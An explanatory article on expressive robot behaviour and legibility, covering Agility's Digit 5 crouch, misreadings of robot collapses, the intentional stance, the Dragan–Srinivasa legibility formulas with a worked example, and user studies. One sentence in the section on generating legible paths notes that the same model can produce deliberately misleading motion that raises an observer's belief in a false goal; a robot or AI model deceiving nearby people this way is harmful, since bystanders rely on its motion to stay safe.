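# Expressive robot behaviour and whether people read a robot's intent correctly

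## What it means to read a robot's intent

Expressive robot behaviour is anything a robot does that conveys something beyond the task itself, through motion, posture, gaze, lights, sounds or words. Engineers design some of this behaviour, but much of it is accidental, because people draw conclusions from how a robot moves whether or not anyone meant the movement to communicate anything. Researchers in human-robot interaction study which of these conclusions are right and what happens when they are wrong.

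Makers of industrial robots long avoided the problem by putting a barrier between the machine and the worker. Some now want to remove the barrier, and delivery robots and driverless cars never had one. Many of the people near these machines are *bystanders*, who neither operate the robot nor are trained to work with it. A bystander must rely mostly on what the robot is doing to tell whether it is about to turn.

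A humanoid from Agility Robotics, a company in Salem, Oregon, shows how much people can read into one movement. Agility presented the robot, Digit 5, in September 2026 as fit to work near people without the barriers that earlier Digits needed. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), it uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby, stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision, and gives visual and auditory alerts when it is about to move. *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми* (Фокин, 2026) gives its height as 1.81 metres and its weight as 129 kilograms. Agility describes the sitting movement as "assuming a seated position", while Фокин's Russian headline describes it as squatting. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, wrote of the same movement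 in a promotional video that the robot "cowers in apparent fear and drops to its knees" when a person comes round a corner.

Lowering a humanoid to the floor makes it safer, which is probably the reason for the crouch. Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but a robot on two legs has to keep balancing and falls without it. *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics' account of its safety work from before the launch, describes an earlier Digit whose safety controller sat outside its body, and which would fall if communication failed. Agility later added a controlled stop, in which the robot comes to rest before the power goes off. MIT Technology Review reported that a study group of the engineering association IEEE regards physical stability as the main safety problem with humanoids. A robot that is already sitting has less far to fall and cannot easily step into anyone.

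### Four conclusions from one movement

Suppose a warehouse worker comes round a corner and the robot Digit 5 sinks to its knees. She may conclude that it will stay where it is (its next action), that it is trying not to hurt her (its goal), that it has seen her (what it can sense or do), or that it is frightened (what it feels).

Different facts settle each of these. The next few seconds show whether it stays put. The control software and the people who wrote it can answer for the goal; Lindblom and Alenljung, two Swedish researchers who work on how to evaluate robots, borrow from the writer David Mindell the point that anyone dealing with a robot is also dealing with its designer, whose purposes are built into it. Tests of the sensors show what it can detect. For feeling there is no agreed test, but nothing in Agility's description of the machine calls for fear to explain the crouch. (Whether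 a display of feeling deceives people is a dispute of its own.)

A person can be wrong about what a robot feels but right about what it has detected and what it will do. A worker who thinks Digit is afraid is wrong, as far as anyone has reason to believe, but she may be right that it has detected her and will not walk into her. Her colleague dismisses the idea that a machine can be frightened, but assumes that Digit always detects everyone, from every side. He is right about the feeling, but if Digit's sensors are less reliable than he assumes, he is the one in danger.

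His mistake is easy to make because the crouch is only one of several responses. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica, as quoted by Tangermann, that the robot can take "a variety of different mitigations" depending on the human presence it detects. It may step aside, or stand still while someone passes. A Digit that carries on with its work may have detected a worker and found her far enough away, or it may have missed her, and the two could look alike to her. Knowing that it crouches when it sees people would not tell her when it has failed to see her. Stopping is ambiguous too. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Peggy Johnson of Agility explains that a humanoid coming down an aisle must first recognise that she is "a human, not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself. Someone who sees a robot halt cannot tell from that alone whether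 it has recognised a person or a pillar.

Mistakes about feeling can also be harmful, since they can lead to mistakes about the other three. Fear implies concern for one's own safety. A frightened animal may bolt, or lash out if cornered, so a worker who took the fear seriously might back off to give the robot an escape route. If Digit's controller holds the stop while a person is within range, the robot will neither bolt nor lash out. Both readings fit the crouch equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what the robot will do next.

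People gave a more extravagant reading of an earlier Digit, which collapsed while moving boxes at a trade show in Chicago in March 2023. They shared the video with captions saying, in effect, that the robot had despaired of its job after 15 minutes and killed itself. Swann (2023) checked the story in *Do robots get tired of working, too?* The robot had performed for about 20 hours over four days and had fallen a few times, and Agility said the likely cause of the collapse was a software bug or minor sensor error. Some of the captions were surely jokes. But the video did support one conclusion about the robot's ability, that it sometimes falls over. Anyone standing next to it would have wanted to know that, and the talk of despair drew attention away from it.

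A third humanoid went down on stage at the Computex trade fair in Taipei. TechRadar's *This hilarious robot collapse reminds me that robot development is nowhere near* describes it collapsing "lifelessly" with one hand raised "as if in defeat", and offers an onboard error or a flat battery as possible causes. Qualcomm, whose chip the robot ran on, replied that a communication glitch had triggered a fault and that the robot had then carried out its "safe-collapse" sequence, lowering itself to its knees to protect its surroundings. Qualcomm had an interest in a favourable account, but if its account is correct, the reporter recognised that something had failed but mistook a controlled descent for an uncontrolled one. It also means that one humanoid kneels because a person is near and another because of a fault, so a worker who had learned what kneeling means on the first would misread the second.

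### Why people see purpose in moving objects

A robot doesn't need a humanoid body for people to read intent in its movement. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film in which two triangles and a disc move about, in and out of a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked one group simply to write down what happened, and nearly everyone wrote a story about characters who chase, fight and escape. The shapes had no faces or limbs, so the viewers must have got the story from which shape approached or retreated, how fast and when. In *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, Reinhardt and Bengler (2021) take the film as evidence that designers can use motion to convey intentions even when a robot looks nothing like a person.

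People may interpret the same robot motion differently. Reinhardt and Bengler work on a "back-off", in which a wheeled robot that meets someone at a narrow passage reverses a little to show that the person may go first. They also describe work by Heather Knight, published in 2014, in which people moved an object between two points to make it seem happy, sad, confident, shy or rushed. A direct path with hesitations conveyed shyness most clearly. A hesitating robot might therefore strike one onlooker as polite, which lets them predict who will go first, and another as timid, which may give them only an impression of its character.

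The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the habit of mind behind all this the *intentional stance*. Taking this stance towards something means treating it, in his words, "as if it were a rational agent". One asks what it would believe, given where it is and what it can detect, and what it would want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. For example, a chess player who expects a program to defend its queen is using the stance, usually successfully, without supposing that the program minds losing.

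The words "as if" matter because the stance is a method of prediction and doesn't require believing in an inner life. Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. One can also predict a machine from what its makers built it to do, or in principle from its physics, but a bystander rarely knows enough about the design and never has time for the physics. The way people talk about a robot doesn't show what they believe about it. Tangermann wrote of "apparent fear", under a heading that played the story for laughs, which is compatible with thinking the robot feels nothing.

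Lindblom and Alenljung (2020), in *The ANEMONE*, conclude from Dennett that what matters for robot design is that people take the intentional stance, not whether robots really have intentions. This seems right, but the stance gives good predictions only when the beliefs and goals a person attributes to the robot match what its sensors and controller are doing. If a person attributes to Digit the belief that someone is standing behind it, when it has no view behind it, they will confidently make a false prediction. Lindblom and Alenljung accept that people do not automatically read robots correctly, and their paper proposes a method for evaluating whether they do.

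### Terms

A robot's *intent* is what its controller is set to do next or the goal it is set to reach, and the term doesn't imply that the robot has a mind. An engineer can often look up the intent of a conventionally programmed robot. This is harder with *embodied AI*, which is an AI system, usually a learned model, that controls a physical body. One example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which controls the humanoid Apollo.

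*Legibility* is how quickly, confidently and correctly an observer can infer a robot's intent from its behaviour so far. A delivery robot that bears left well before a junction is legible if people on the pavement can tell early on that it will turn left. Reinhardt and Bengler similarly define legible movement as movement from which an observer with an unobstructed and undistorted view can infer the intention efficiently and confidently. Shelves in a warehouse can easily block that view. The definition must also include "correctly", because an observer can be quick and confident but wrong. A *misreading* is a confident but false inference about a robot's intent, awareness or ability, such as assuming that a robot has seen you because its head points your way when its cameras are switched off.

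*Predictability* is how closely a robot's motion matches what an observer who already knows its goal would expect. If a worker knows that a robot is going to its charging dock, and it takes the obvious route, its motion is predictable. Predictability can conflict with how clearly the motion reveals the goal to someone who doesn't know it. A robot that swings wide to show a stranger where it is going may puzzle a colleague who knew the destination and expected a straight line. Roboticists have written formulas for both properties.

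Robots convey intent through implicit cues and explicit signals. An *implicit cue* is information in the way the robot moves or holds itself, such as backing off at a narrow passage. Digit's crouch is an implicit cue, quite possibly one that nobody designed as a cue. An *explicit signal* is a display that exists only to communicate. Digit 5's alerts before it moves are explicit signals, and so are the LED eyes of an earlier Digit, which indicate which way it will turn, according to Tech Newsday's *Agility Robotics unveils human-shaped robots designed for warehouse work* (2023). An *external display*, or eHMI (external human-machine interface), is a light, screen or sound on the outside of an automated vehicle that signals to other road users, such as a lamp that shows pedestrians the car is giving way.

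Trust here means reliance, which people show in their behaviour and not only in questionnaire answers. *Calibrated trust* is reliance that matches how reliable the robot is in a given situation. For example, a worker might walk in front of a robot in a bright aisle, where it detects people dependably, but keep her distance where stacked pallets block its view. *Overtrust* is more reliance than the robot's reliability warrants. If someone steps in close behind a robot because it stopped yesterday when he approached from the front, he is overtrusting it unless it detects people equally well from behind.

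### When a cue helps

An expressive cue helps if it lets people predict what a robot will do, including what it will fail to notice or do, sooner or more accurately. Testing this requires comparing people who see the robot with the cue to people who see it without, and checking both groups' predictions against what the robot then does.

People can like a robot more without reading its intent any better. Tangermann found Digit's crouch "oddly reassuring", but if a worker still can't tell any better when the robot will move, the reassurance may only bring her closer to a 129-kilogram machine. An irritating beep that reliably comes before each step conveys intent better than a charming gesture that doesn't help her predict the robot's movement.

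How well people read a robot and how much they enjoy using it are somewhat connected. Lindblom and Alenljung treat the reading of robots as part of user experience, meaning the feelings people have while using a technology. They expect someone who can follow a robot's actions to feel more in control and so have a better experience. This is plausible, but a good experience doesn't show that someone read the robot correctly, since people can enjoy a robot for its voice or shape.

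People may also be wrong about what makes a robot's intent clear. Reinhardt and Bengler put 50 participants in a virtual corridor with delivery robots from about 17 centimetres to 1.2 metres long. Participants set the shortest backward movement that they thought would show the robot was giving way, and the speed they preferred for it. They wanted longer movements from larger robots, while the angle of view made little difference. Designers can use this to scale the movement to the robot's size. But the participants already knew what the movement meant, so the study didn't test whether people can tell from it that a robot will yield. Testing that would require showing the movement to people who have never had it explained to them, asking what the robot will do next, and comparing their answers with what it does.

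## The mathematical model of legible motion

A robot that clears tables moves slightly differently for every cup, so engineers can't show people every movement in advance and ask how they read it. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) wrote formulas that a robot's planning software can use to estimate what an observer would conclude from a path before the robot takes it. Roboticists still use these formulas to score legibility, including in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026).

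The formulas start from two inferences that the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely distinguish. Legibility depends on inferring a goal from an action, as when someone sees a colleague pour beans into a grinder and infers that she wants coffee. Predictability depends on inferring an action from a goal, as when someone who already knows that she wants coffee expects her to pour beans into the grinder. Dragan and colleagues argued that the two properties often conflict, whereas many roboticists had assumed that a robot moving as people expect would automatically make its purpose clear.

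The most predictable path maximises P(path | goal), the probability of the path given the goal, while the most legible path maximises P(goal | path so far), the probability of the goal given the path so far.

### How the observer forms a belief

The observer in the model expects the robot to be efficient. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action, and there is evidence that people apply it to robots as well as to each other. To use it, an engineer has to choose a *cost function*, C, which gives every path a number, lower for more efficient paths. Path length is the simplest choice. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) mostly uses the square of the speed, summed over the whole movement, which favours smooth and direct motion.

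The observer allows for small deviations from the most efficient path, so Dragan and Srinivasa make a path's probability proportional to exp(−C), where C is its cost. Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

Now suppose the robot's hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, and the observer wants to know whether it is going to a particular goal G. Many complete paths to G begin with the movement seen so far. The model adds up the probabilities of all of them and divides by the total for every path from S to G. Adding up infinitely many paths is hard, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum by the cheapest way of finishing. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, then gives the observer's belief in G:

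$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

Here ξ is the path, C[ξ] with the subscript S→Q is the cost so far, and V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G. P(G) is the probability the observer gave G before the robot moved, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The numerator measures how efficient it would be to reach G by way of Q, and the denominator measures how efficient the best path from the start would have been. Without the denominator, the observer would favour whichever object was nearest.

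The cost so far is the same for every goal the observer is considering, so it cancels, leaving V_G(S) − V_G(Q), the progress the hand has made towards each goal. The observer's belief therefore depends on where the hand started and where it is now, but not on the route it took in between.

### A worked example

Suppose two bottles stand about 43 centimetres apart, each a metre from the robot's hand, and the robot is going to pick up the right-hand one. The observer at first thinks either is equally likely, so the prior probabilities cancel. The cost is path length in units of ten centimetres, so each bottle starts at a cost of 10.0 and the starting costs also cancel.

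The robot reaches straight for the right bottle. After 40 centimetres the remaining cost is 6.0 to the right bottle and 6.6 to the left, so the observer's belief in "right" is

$$\frac{e^{-6.0}}{e^{-6.0} + e^{-6.6}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.6}} \approx 0.65$$

The hand has covered two fifths of the distance, and the observer would still be wrong about one time in three.

If the hand instead swings out to the right, about ten centimetres wide of its target, before turning in, the remaining cost to the right bottle at the widest point is again 6.0, but the cost to the left bottle is 8.0. The difference is 2.0 instead of 0.6, so the belief in "right" rises to 1/(1 + e^−2.0), or about 0.88. The swing works because it takes the hand further from the left bottle, but it lengthens the total path from 100 to about 110 centimetres.

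These figures depend on the unit. In centimetres, the first difference would be 6 instead of 0.6, and the same straight reach would leave the observer 99.8% sure. Whoever sets up the model must therefore decide how much an extra centimetre changes the observer's confidence. That is a claim about people and has to come from outside the formula.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, use this freedom to represent distraction by dividing every cost by a number λ, which is larger for a less attentive observer. With λ = 4, the difference of 2.0 for the wide reach shrinks to 0.5, and belief in "right" falls from 0.88 to about 0.62. After the straight reach, it falls from 0.65 to 0.54. As λ grows without limit, the observer comes to see all the goals as equally likely, and as λ approaches zero, the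 observer becomes certain of the goal with the lowest cost.

The parameter λ describes only one kind of inattention, in which a person sees the movement but draws a weak conclusion from it. A pedestrian looking at a phone is more likely to miss the first two seconds, then glance up and decide quickly. Raising λ only makes the observer less sure, so it can't represent a distracted person who confidently misreads the robot.

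### Scoring a whole path

The belief formula applies to one moment. To compare whole paths, Dragan and colleagues average the belief in the true goal, G*, over the movement, and give early moments more weight:

$$\text{Legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T w(t)\, b(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T w(t)\, dt}$$

Here b(t) is the observer's belief in G* at time t, and T is the time at which the movement ends. The weight w(t) is usually T − t, the time left. An early correct belief counts more than a late one because by the end everyone can see which bottle the hand has reached.

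In the example, suppose both reaches take the same time and the wide one goes straight out to its widest point, then straight in to the bottle. Five moments are enough for a rough score.

| Share of the movement completed | 0 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Belief in "right", straight reach | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Belief in "right", wide reach | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

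The weighted averages are 0.61 for the straight reach and 0.70 for the wide one. Someone working next to the robot and waiting to take the other bottle will probably act once they are sure enough of the robot's goal, but the score doesn't include a threshold for this. A path that keeps the observer's confidence in the correct goal at 0.7 can score as well as one that starts lower and then makes the goal almost certain.

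To generate a legible path, the planner starts with the most predictable one and changes it a little at a time, each time in the direction that raises its legibility score. In a scene with two objects, the path bulges away from the wrong one, and it bulges more when the objects are closer together. Dragan and Srinivasa did not program this exaggeration, a classic principle of Disney animation; it results from maximizing the score. The gain in legibility can be modest. A legible reach by HERB, a two-armed research robot, scored 0.67 for legibility against 0.63 for the predictable reach, and 0.42 for predictability against 0.54. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* shows that the same model can also produce misleading motion, by raising an observer's belief in a goal the robot is not heading for.

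### The limit on exaggeration

A planner that maximizes only the legibility score may never stop exaggerating the robot's motion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) proved this in *Generating Legible Motion* for a scene with two goals and their squared-speed cost. Moving any path slightly further from the wrong goal raises its score, so the motion can become arbitrarily unpredictable while the score keeps rising.

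A real observer would not go along with this. If the hand sweeps off to the far side of the room, people may decide that the robot is broken, or that it is after something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore allow the planner to consider only paths whose total cost stays below a limit, β:

$$C[\xi] \le \beta$$

They call the permitted paths a *trust region* because they trust the model of the observer only inside it. In the example above, the wide reach has a cost of 11.0, so a limit of 12 would allow it, but a limit of 10.5 would rule it out and the robot would have to make a smaller swing.

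The model doesn't determine β, the limit that sets the trust region. Dragan and Srinivasa looked for a suitable value by experiment and found that legibility stopped improving beyond an intermediate limit. They also suggest setting β according to how ambiguous the scene is. They acknowledge that the trust region keeps the planner away from paths on which the model fails but doesn't correct the model.

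The limit also doesn't guarantee that the robot keeps its distance from obstacles. When Dragan and Srinivasa included obstacles in the cost, the legible path passed much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because doing so distinguished the two goals. The limit applies to the path's total cost, so a lower cost in one part can offset a near miss in another. If the obstacle might be a person, the planner needs a minimum clearance that it cannot reduce to make the motion clearer.

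### When the obvious path is also the clear one

By Bayes' rule, a robot can be legible without exaggerating if its efficient path to the true goal would be very unlikely for every other goal. If the two bottles had stood on opposite sides of the hand, a straight reach of 40 centimetres would have left costs of 6.0 and 14.0, and the observer would have been more than 99.9% sure of the goal. A detour in such a scene would make the robot barely more legible.

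Predictable and legible motion can also coincide when the straight path doesn't clearly show the robot's goal. If three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, any swing to the side suggests one of its neighbours instead. The straight reach is then the most legible path available, though it may not be very legible. To make the goal clearer, someone would have to space the objects further apart, or the robot would have to add an explicit signal such as a light or a spoken word.

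### Where the observer stands

The model so far assumes that the observer knows exactly where the hand is in three dimensions. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa instead model what a person sees from a particular place. They project the path and the goals onto a flat image in front of the observer, as a camera would, and compute the cost in that image. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

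The observer's viewpoint can change the direction in which the robot should exaggerate its motion. A person sitting across the table easily sees a swing to the right, but a person beside the robot looks along the direction of the swing and barely notices it. The further bottle appears higher in that person's view than the nearer one, so lifting the hand is a better signal. The two exaggerated paths take the robot the same effort, but each is less clear from the other viewpoint. In a test with a simulated arm, planning for the viewpoint raised correct guesses about the goal from 20% to 44%, though most guesses were still wrong.

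Nikolaidis and colleagues also model observers whose view is blocked for part of the movement. While the hand is behind a box, the observer estimates its position from elapsed time. The hand's hidden motion doesn't change this estimate, so the planner sends the hand straight through the hidden stretch and uses the saved cost for a bigger swing where the person can see it. Once the hand reappears, its hidden route has no effect on the observer's belief, for the same reason that the cost so far cancelled earlier.

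A warehouse robot may have people on several sides, but it can take only one path, which may make its goal clear to one person and unclear to another. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) addresses planning for multiple observers, using the same model of how each one infers the goal. An engineer has to decide whose view counts most. It may be sensible to prioritise the person nearest the robot's path, since a wrong guess would put that person at most risk.

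### Destination and passing side

A robot reaching for a bottle has an obvious goal, but it is less obvious what a robot in a corridor should make clear. Someone walking towards it can usually see that it is heading for the other end, but needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues point out that signalling the destination doesn't help with this. The efficient path to the far end is predictable, and it is also legible because it rules out the near end as the goal, yet it may run straight at the pedestrian.

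The same model can signal which side the robot will pass on if the list of goals is changed. One version places an artificial target to the left of the corridor's end and another to the right, and the robot moves to make its chosen target clear. The belief formula stays the same. A second method, *social momentum*, uses no artificial targets. It treats the robot and the pedestrian as a pair turning about each other as they pass. The direction of turning shows the side, and its strength shows how clearly the pair are committed to that side.

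A passing side also differs from a bottle because the robot may have to change it. The robot can choose a side at random and keep to it, or predict which side the pedestrian will take and choose the other. Goyal and colleagues found that people in their hallway moved more smoothly around robots that signalled a side than around one that signalled its destination, and rated the adaptive versions as more competent than the fixed one. But the legibility score is poorly suited to adaptive robots because it treats the true goal as fixed and rewards early clarity. If the robot clearly signals "left" and then switches to "right", the first signal was correct when given but leaves the pedestrian expecting the wrong side. An adaptive robot might do better to wait until it is unlikely to switch before signalling.

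*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to another kind of intent, the robot's guess about the goal of the user it is helping. The robot's motion should show the user this guess. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability if the user wanted the inferred goal and its probability under the strongest rival goal. It is negative when the action fits a rival goal better. Presumably, a user who sees a wrong guess early has more time to correct it.

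### Assumptions about the observer

The probabilities in the formula always add up to one over a fixed list of goals, so the observer cannot conclude "none of these". The planner also cannot allow for a goal that is on the observer's list but not on its own. Suppose the table in the example also holds a cup, a metre from the hand's starting point and directly in line with the wide swing. At the widest point of the swing, an observer who considers all three objects equally likely at the start would give the cup a probability of 0.71 and the right-hand bottle 0.26. After a straight reach of 40 centimetres, the bottle would be the most likely goal, at 0.49. The exaggerated motion would therefore make this observer fairly confident in the wrong object, whereas the straight reach would have led to a hesitant but correct guess. A bystander who knows little about the robot could easily consider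 goals that the planner doesn't, since the goals people think a robot might have depend partly on what they think it can do.

The planner's measure of efficiency must also match the observer's. This is easy for a dot moving on a screen, because nearly everyone expects a straight line, but harder for a machine with two arms and many joints. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without technical training how they expected HERB to reach for a bottle, they got five different answers. One person expected the hand to swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object, another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to push against the other object for support. A planner that assumes a straight line would be wrong about all five, and no other single cost function would fit them all. This seems to be the model's most serious weakness, because both scores depend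 on C.

Engineers could learn the observer's expectations from data. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that earlier planners relied on hand-written models of the observer, and proposes learning the model instead. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the cost function from movements that the observer demonstrates. They also tried letting people get used to the robot's way of moving, and report that this helps but has severe limits, especially when the motion looks unnatural. Neither approach is much use on a pavement, where the robot meets each person once and has no time to learn their expectations or get them used to its motion.

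Finally, the observer in the model expects the robot to move efficiently and doesn't suspect that it is exaggerating for their benefit. People do exaggerate for each other. In *Showing versus Doing*, work that goes back to 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) had participants move to one of three goals on a grid. Some only had to get there, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took the more revealing route. Those who were showing took it on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the rest. Their proposed model has the same structure as the robot's, with a demonstrator choosing paths that would inform an observer who thinks the demonstrator is simply doing the task.

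If people exaggerate their movements to communicate, observers have reason to expect exaggeration. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* describes evidence that 12-month-old infants expect someone acting alone to be efficient, but drop that expectation when two people are working towards a shared goal. The assumption that observers expect efficient motion therefore looks weakest when a robot works alongside someone, as many of the robots that would use legible motion do.

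It isn't clear that this hurts the robot. An observer who expects exaggeration could read a small swing to the right as a deliberate hint and guess the goal sooner. But they might also start looking for a message in the movement instead of trying to work out which object is the goal. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022), people watched a moving dot that stood for a person walking and judged whether the movement was meant to communicate. The further a path departed from the shortest one, the more communicative they judged it to be (correlation 0.80). When barriers on the screen gave a practical reason for the same detours, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7.

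The dot stood for a human being, and many of the paths were stranger than a hand swinging round to a bottle, so the result may apply only partly to robots. It does suggest that people look for a practical reason when a movement seems inefficient. An observer who sees HERB's hand swing wide could take it as a hint about which bottle it is reaching for, or think the robot is avoiding the object next to that bottle. Both explanations point to the correct bottle. In a corridor, however, someone who thinks a robot has swerved round a wet patch may expect it to swing back into their path, when it was showing them which side it meant to pass on.

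## Experiments in which people watch a robot and predict its next move

The formulas for legible motion predict what people will believe, so the simplest test is to show people a robot that has begun to move and ask what it will do next. Most researchers do this with video. They usually also ask people to rate their confidence in their answer from 1 to 7.

Some researchers let participants stop the clip as soon as they feel sure of their prediction, which shows how much movement people want to see before they answer. Others stop the movement at a fixed point, so that everyone sees the same amount. Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025) did this in *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, in which the humanoid robot NICO reached towards a touchscreen in front of 28 participants. The arm stopped after 60% or 80% of the distance, and participants touched the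 spot where they expected it to land. Their average error was 121 millimetres after the shorter movement and 85 millimetres after the longer one.

### Tests of the legible-motion formulas

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether motion that scores well on their formulas is easier to read. The participants watched a character reach for one of two objects close together. The character was a moving dot, the robot HERB or a person. The researchers cropped the person's head out of the picture so that participants could not follow the person's gaze. Each character reached directly in one version and with an exaggerated motion in another.

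Some participants stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated reaches and 5.73 for the direct ones, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. Exaggeration helped, as the formulas predicted, but the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. It helped least with the human character. People who watched the human character exaggerate mostly guessed right but took longer to answer, perhaps because they have firm expectations about how a person reaches for things.

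Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the robot's actual path matched it. Overall, they rated the direct reach as the better match by 0.8 points out of 7, but not for HERB. People found HERB's exaggerated reach at least as natural as its direct one, and some had drawn something like it beforehand.

Dragan and Srinivasa then tested how much exaggeration people can tolerate. They made seven videos of a dot heading for one of two goals, with paths ranging from the direct one to one with a cost limit of 320. Each person saw one video, slowed to 28 seconds, and 297 gave usable answers. Scores rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. The limit accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than in the earlier test.

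The researchers had expected legibility scores to fall again for the widest path, but the scores didn't fall, apparently because of how the researchers measured legibility. Most people who saw that path either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the dot had nearly arrived, so their scores couldn't reflect any confusion about the middle of the path.

Dragan and Srinivasa showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked them to guess the goal, rate their confidence and give an opinion on whether the dot was heading for neither goal. People guessed right more often with a limit of 40 than with either the direct path or a limit of 320. Their confidence, which counted against them if they guessed wrong, was also highest at 40. (The paper gives the p-value for the comparison with 320 as 0.45, presumably a misprint for 0.045, since the test statistic beside it is large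 enough to be significant.) People who saw the widest path were also much more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal. Too much exaggeration does confuse people, but the confusion was detected only when the path stopped at a fixed point.

Legible motion produced much larger gains in the simulation for *Legible Shared Autonomy*, where a robot infers its user's goal and shows which one it has inferred. People identified the inferred goal in 54% of trials with standard assistance, 96% with moderately legible motion and 99% with the most legible motion. But some participants found the most legible version too assertive and preferred the moderate one.

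### When a straight path works as well

Dragan and Srinivasa used scenes with only two possible goals. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people in front of a real two-armed Baxter robot and a row of 15 cups, ten of which it could reach. Participants kept a pointer aimed at the cup they thought the arm was reaching for, so the researchers could see every change of mind. Each person watched 150 eight-second movements.

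People settled on the right cup soonest when the robot's hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup all the way. They were second fastest when the hand pointed but followed an exaggerated curve. They were slowest when the robot took the path that required the least joint movement, which often carried the hand past the cup and back again. People improved most with practice on this path, but it was still the hardest to read after three rounds.

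Zhao and colleagues suggest that exaggeration confuses people when there are many possible targets. That fits the model, in which any swing away from one cup is a swing towards another. However, none of their pairwise tests found a significant difference between the straight and curved paths, so the safer conclusion is that exaggeration didn't help. Their evidence about the hand is stronger. People recognised the target significantly sooner when the hand pointed at the cup than when it pointed at the table, even though it followed the same straight path both times.

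*Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways of generating motion and found that how they compared depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) reviews this work and concludes from it that simple or straight motion can be as expressive as legible motion, depending on how humanlike the robot is.

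Kebüde and colleagues also questioned whether people exaggerate in the first place. They asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles and show which one they wanted through movement alone. Hardly anyone took a visibly wider path. People slowed down, taking an average of 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and opened their hand earlier in the reach. Many also changed their grip, for example by taking the bottle from the top. People do choose more revealing routes when they move across a grid to show someone their goal, but on a grid there is little else they can vary.

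The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm and showed 96 videos of it to 30 people. They scored each guess by the share of the video the person needed before guessing, and counted a wrong guess as the whole video, so lower scores are better. The average score was 0.53 with no cues, 0.63 with exaggeration alone, and 0.44, the best result, with all four cues together. Part of the benefit of slowing down may come from the scoring, because a person's reaction time takes up a smaller share of a longer video.

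Exaggeration may have done poorly because participants watched the robot on a screen. Kebüde and colleagues point out that participants had a single viewpoint with little sense of depth, and that the arm exaggerated only sideways. A robot that planned its movements for this viewpoint might have done better. Still, a designer who adds exaggeration without knowing where people will stand could make a robot harder to read.

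### Animated forethought

Robots often stand still while they plan a movement and then start suddenly. Even robotics researchers have mistaken a planning robot for an idle one and nearly been hit. In *Expressing Thought*, Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) tried to solve this problem with a technique from animated film, in which a character visibly prepares before acting.

Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made clips of the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. In the clips, it opened a door, delivered a drink, ushered someone into a room or asked for help plugging itself in. In one version it showed forethought, for example by looking around the door handle and scratching its head. In the other it made only the movements the task required. The 273 participants watched one version or the other until just before the main action. They wrote down what they thought the robot was trying to do and rated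 how sure they were.

When the robot showed forethought, people were more confident in their predictions (an average of 5.69 out of 7, against 5.20 without it), but they were not significantly more accurate. Accuracy depended far more on the task. People described the robot's aim correctly 84% of the time when it was about to open a door and only 29% of the time when it was ushering someone in, probably because seeing the door was enough to guess the aim.

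The researchers may have missed a real improvement, because they counted an answer as correct only if it contained one of two verbs. For the ushering robot these were "direct" and "greet", so an answer that it was showing a visitor in would have been marked wrong. But if the result is correct, forethought can make a misreading more likely, since people become more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

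In Takayama and colleagues' experiment, reported in *Expressing Thought*, showing forethought made the robot more appealing and approachable but not measurably easier to read, despite the paper's reputation for showing that animation makes robots more readable. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, however, concludes more generally that animation techniques help people understand what a robot intends to do.

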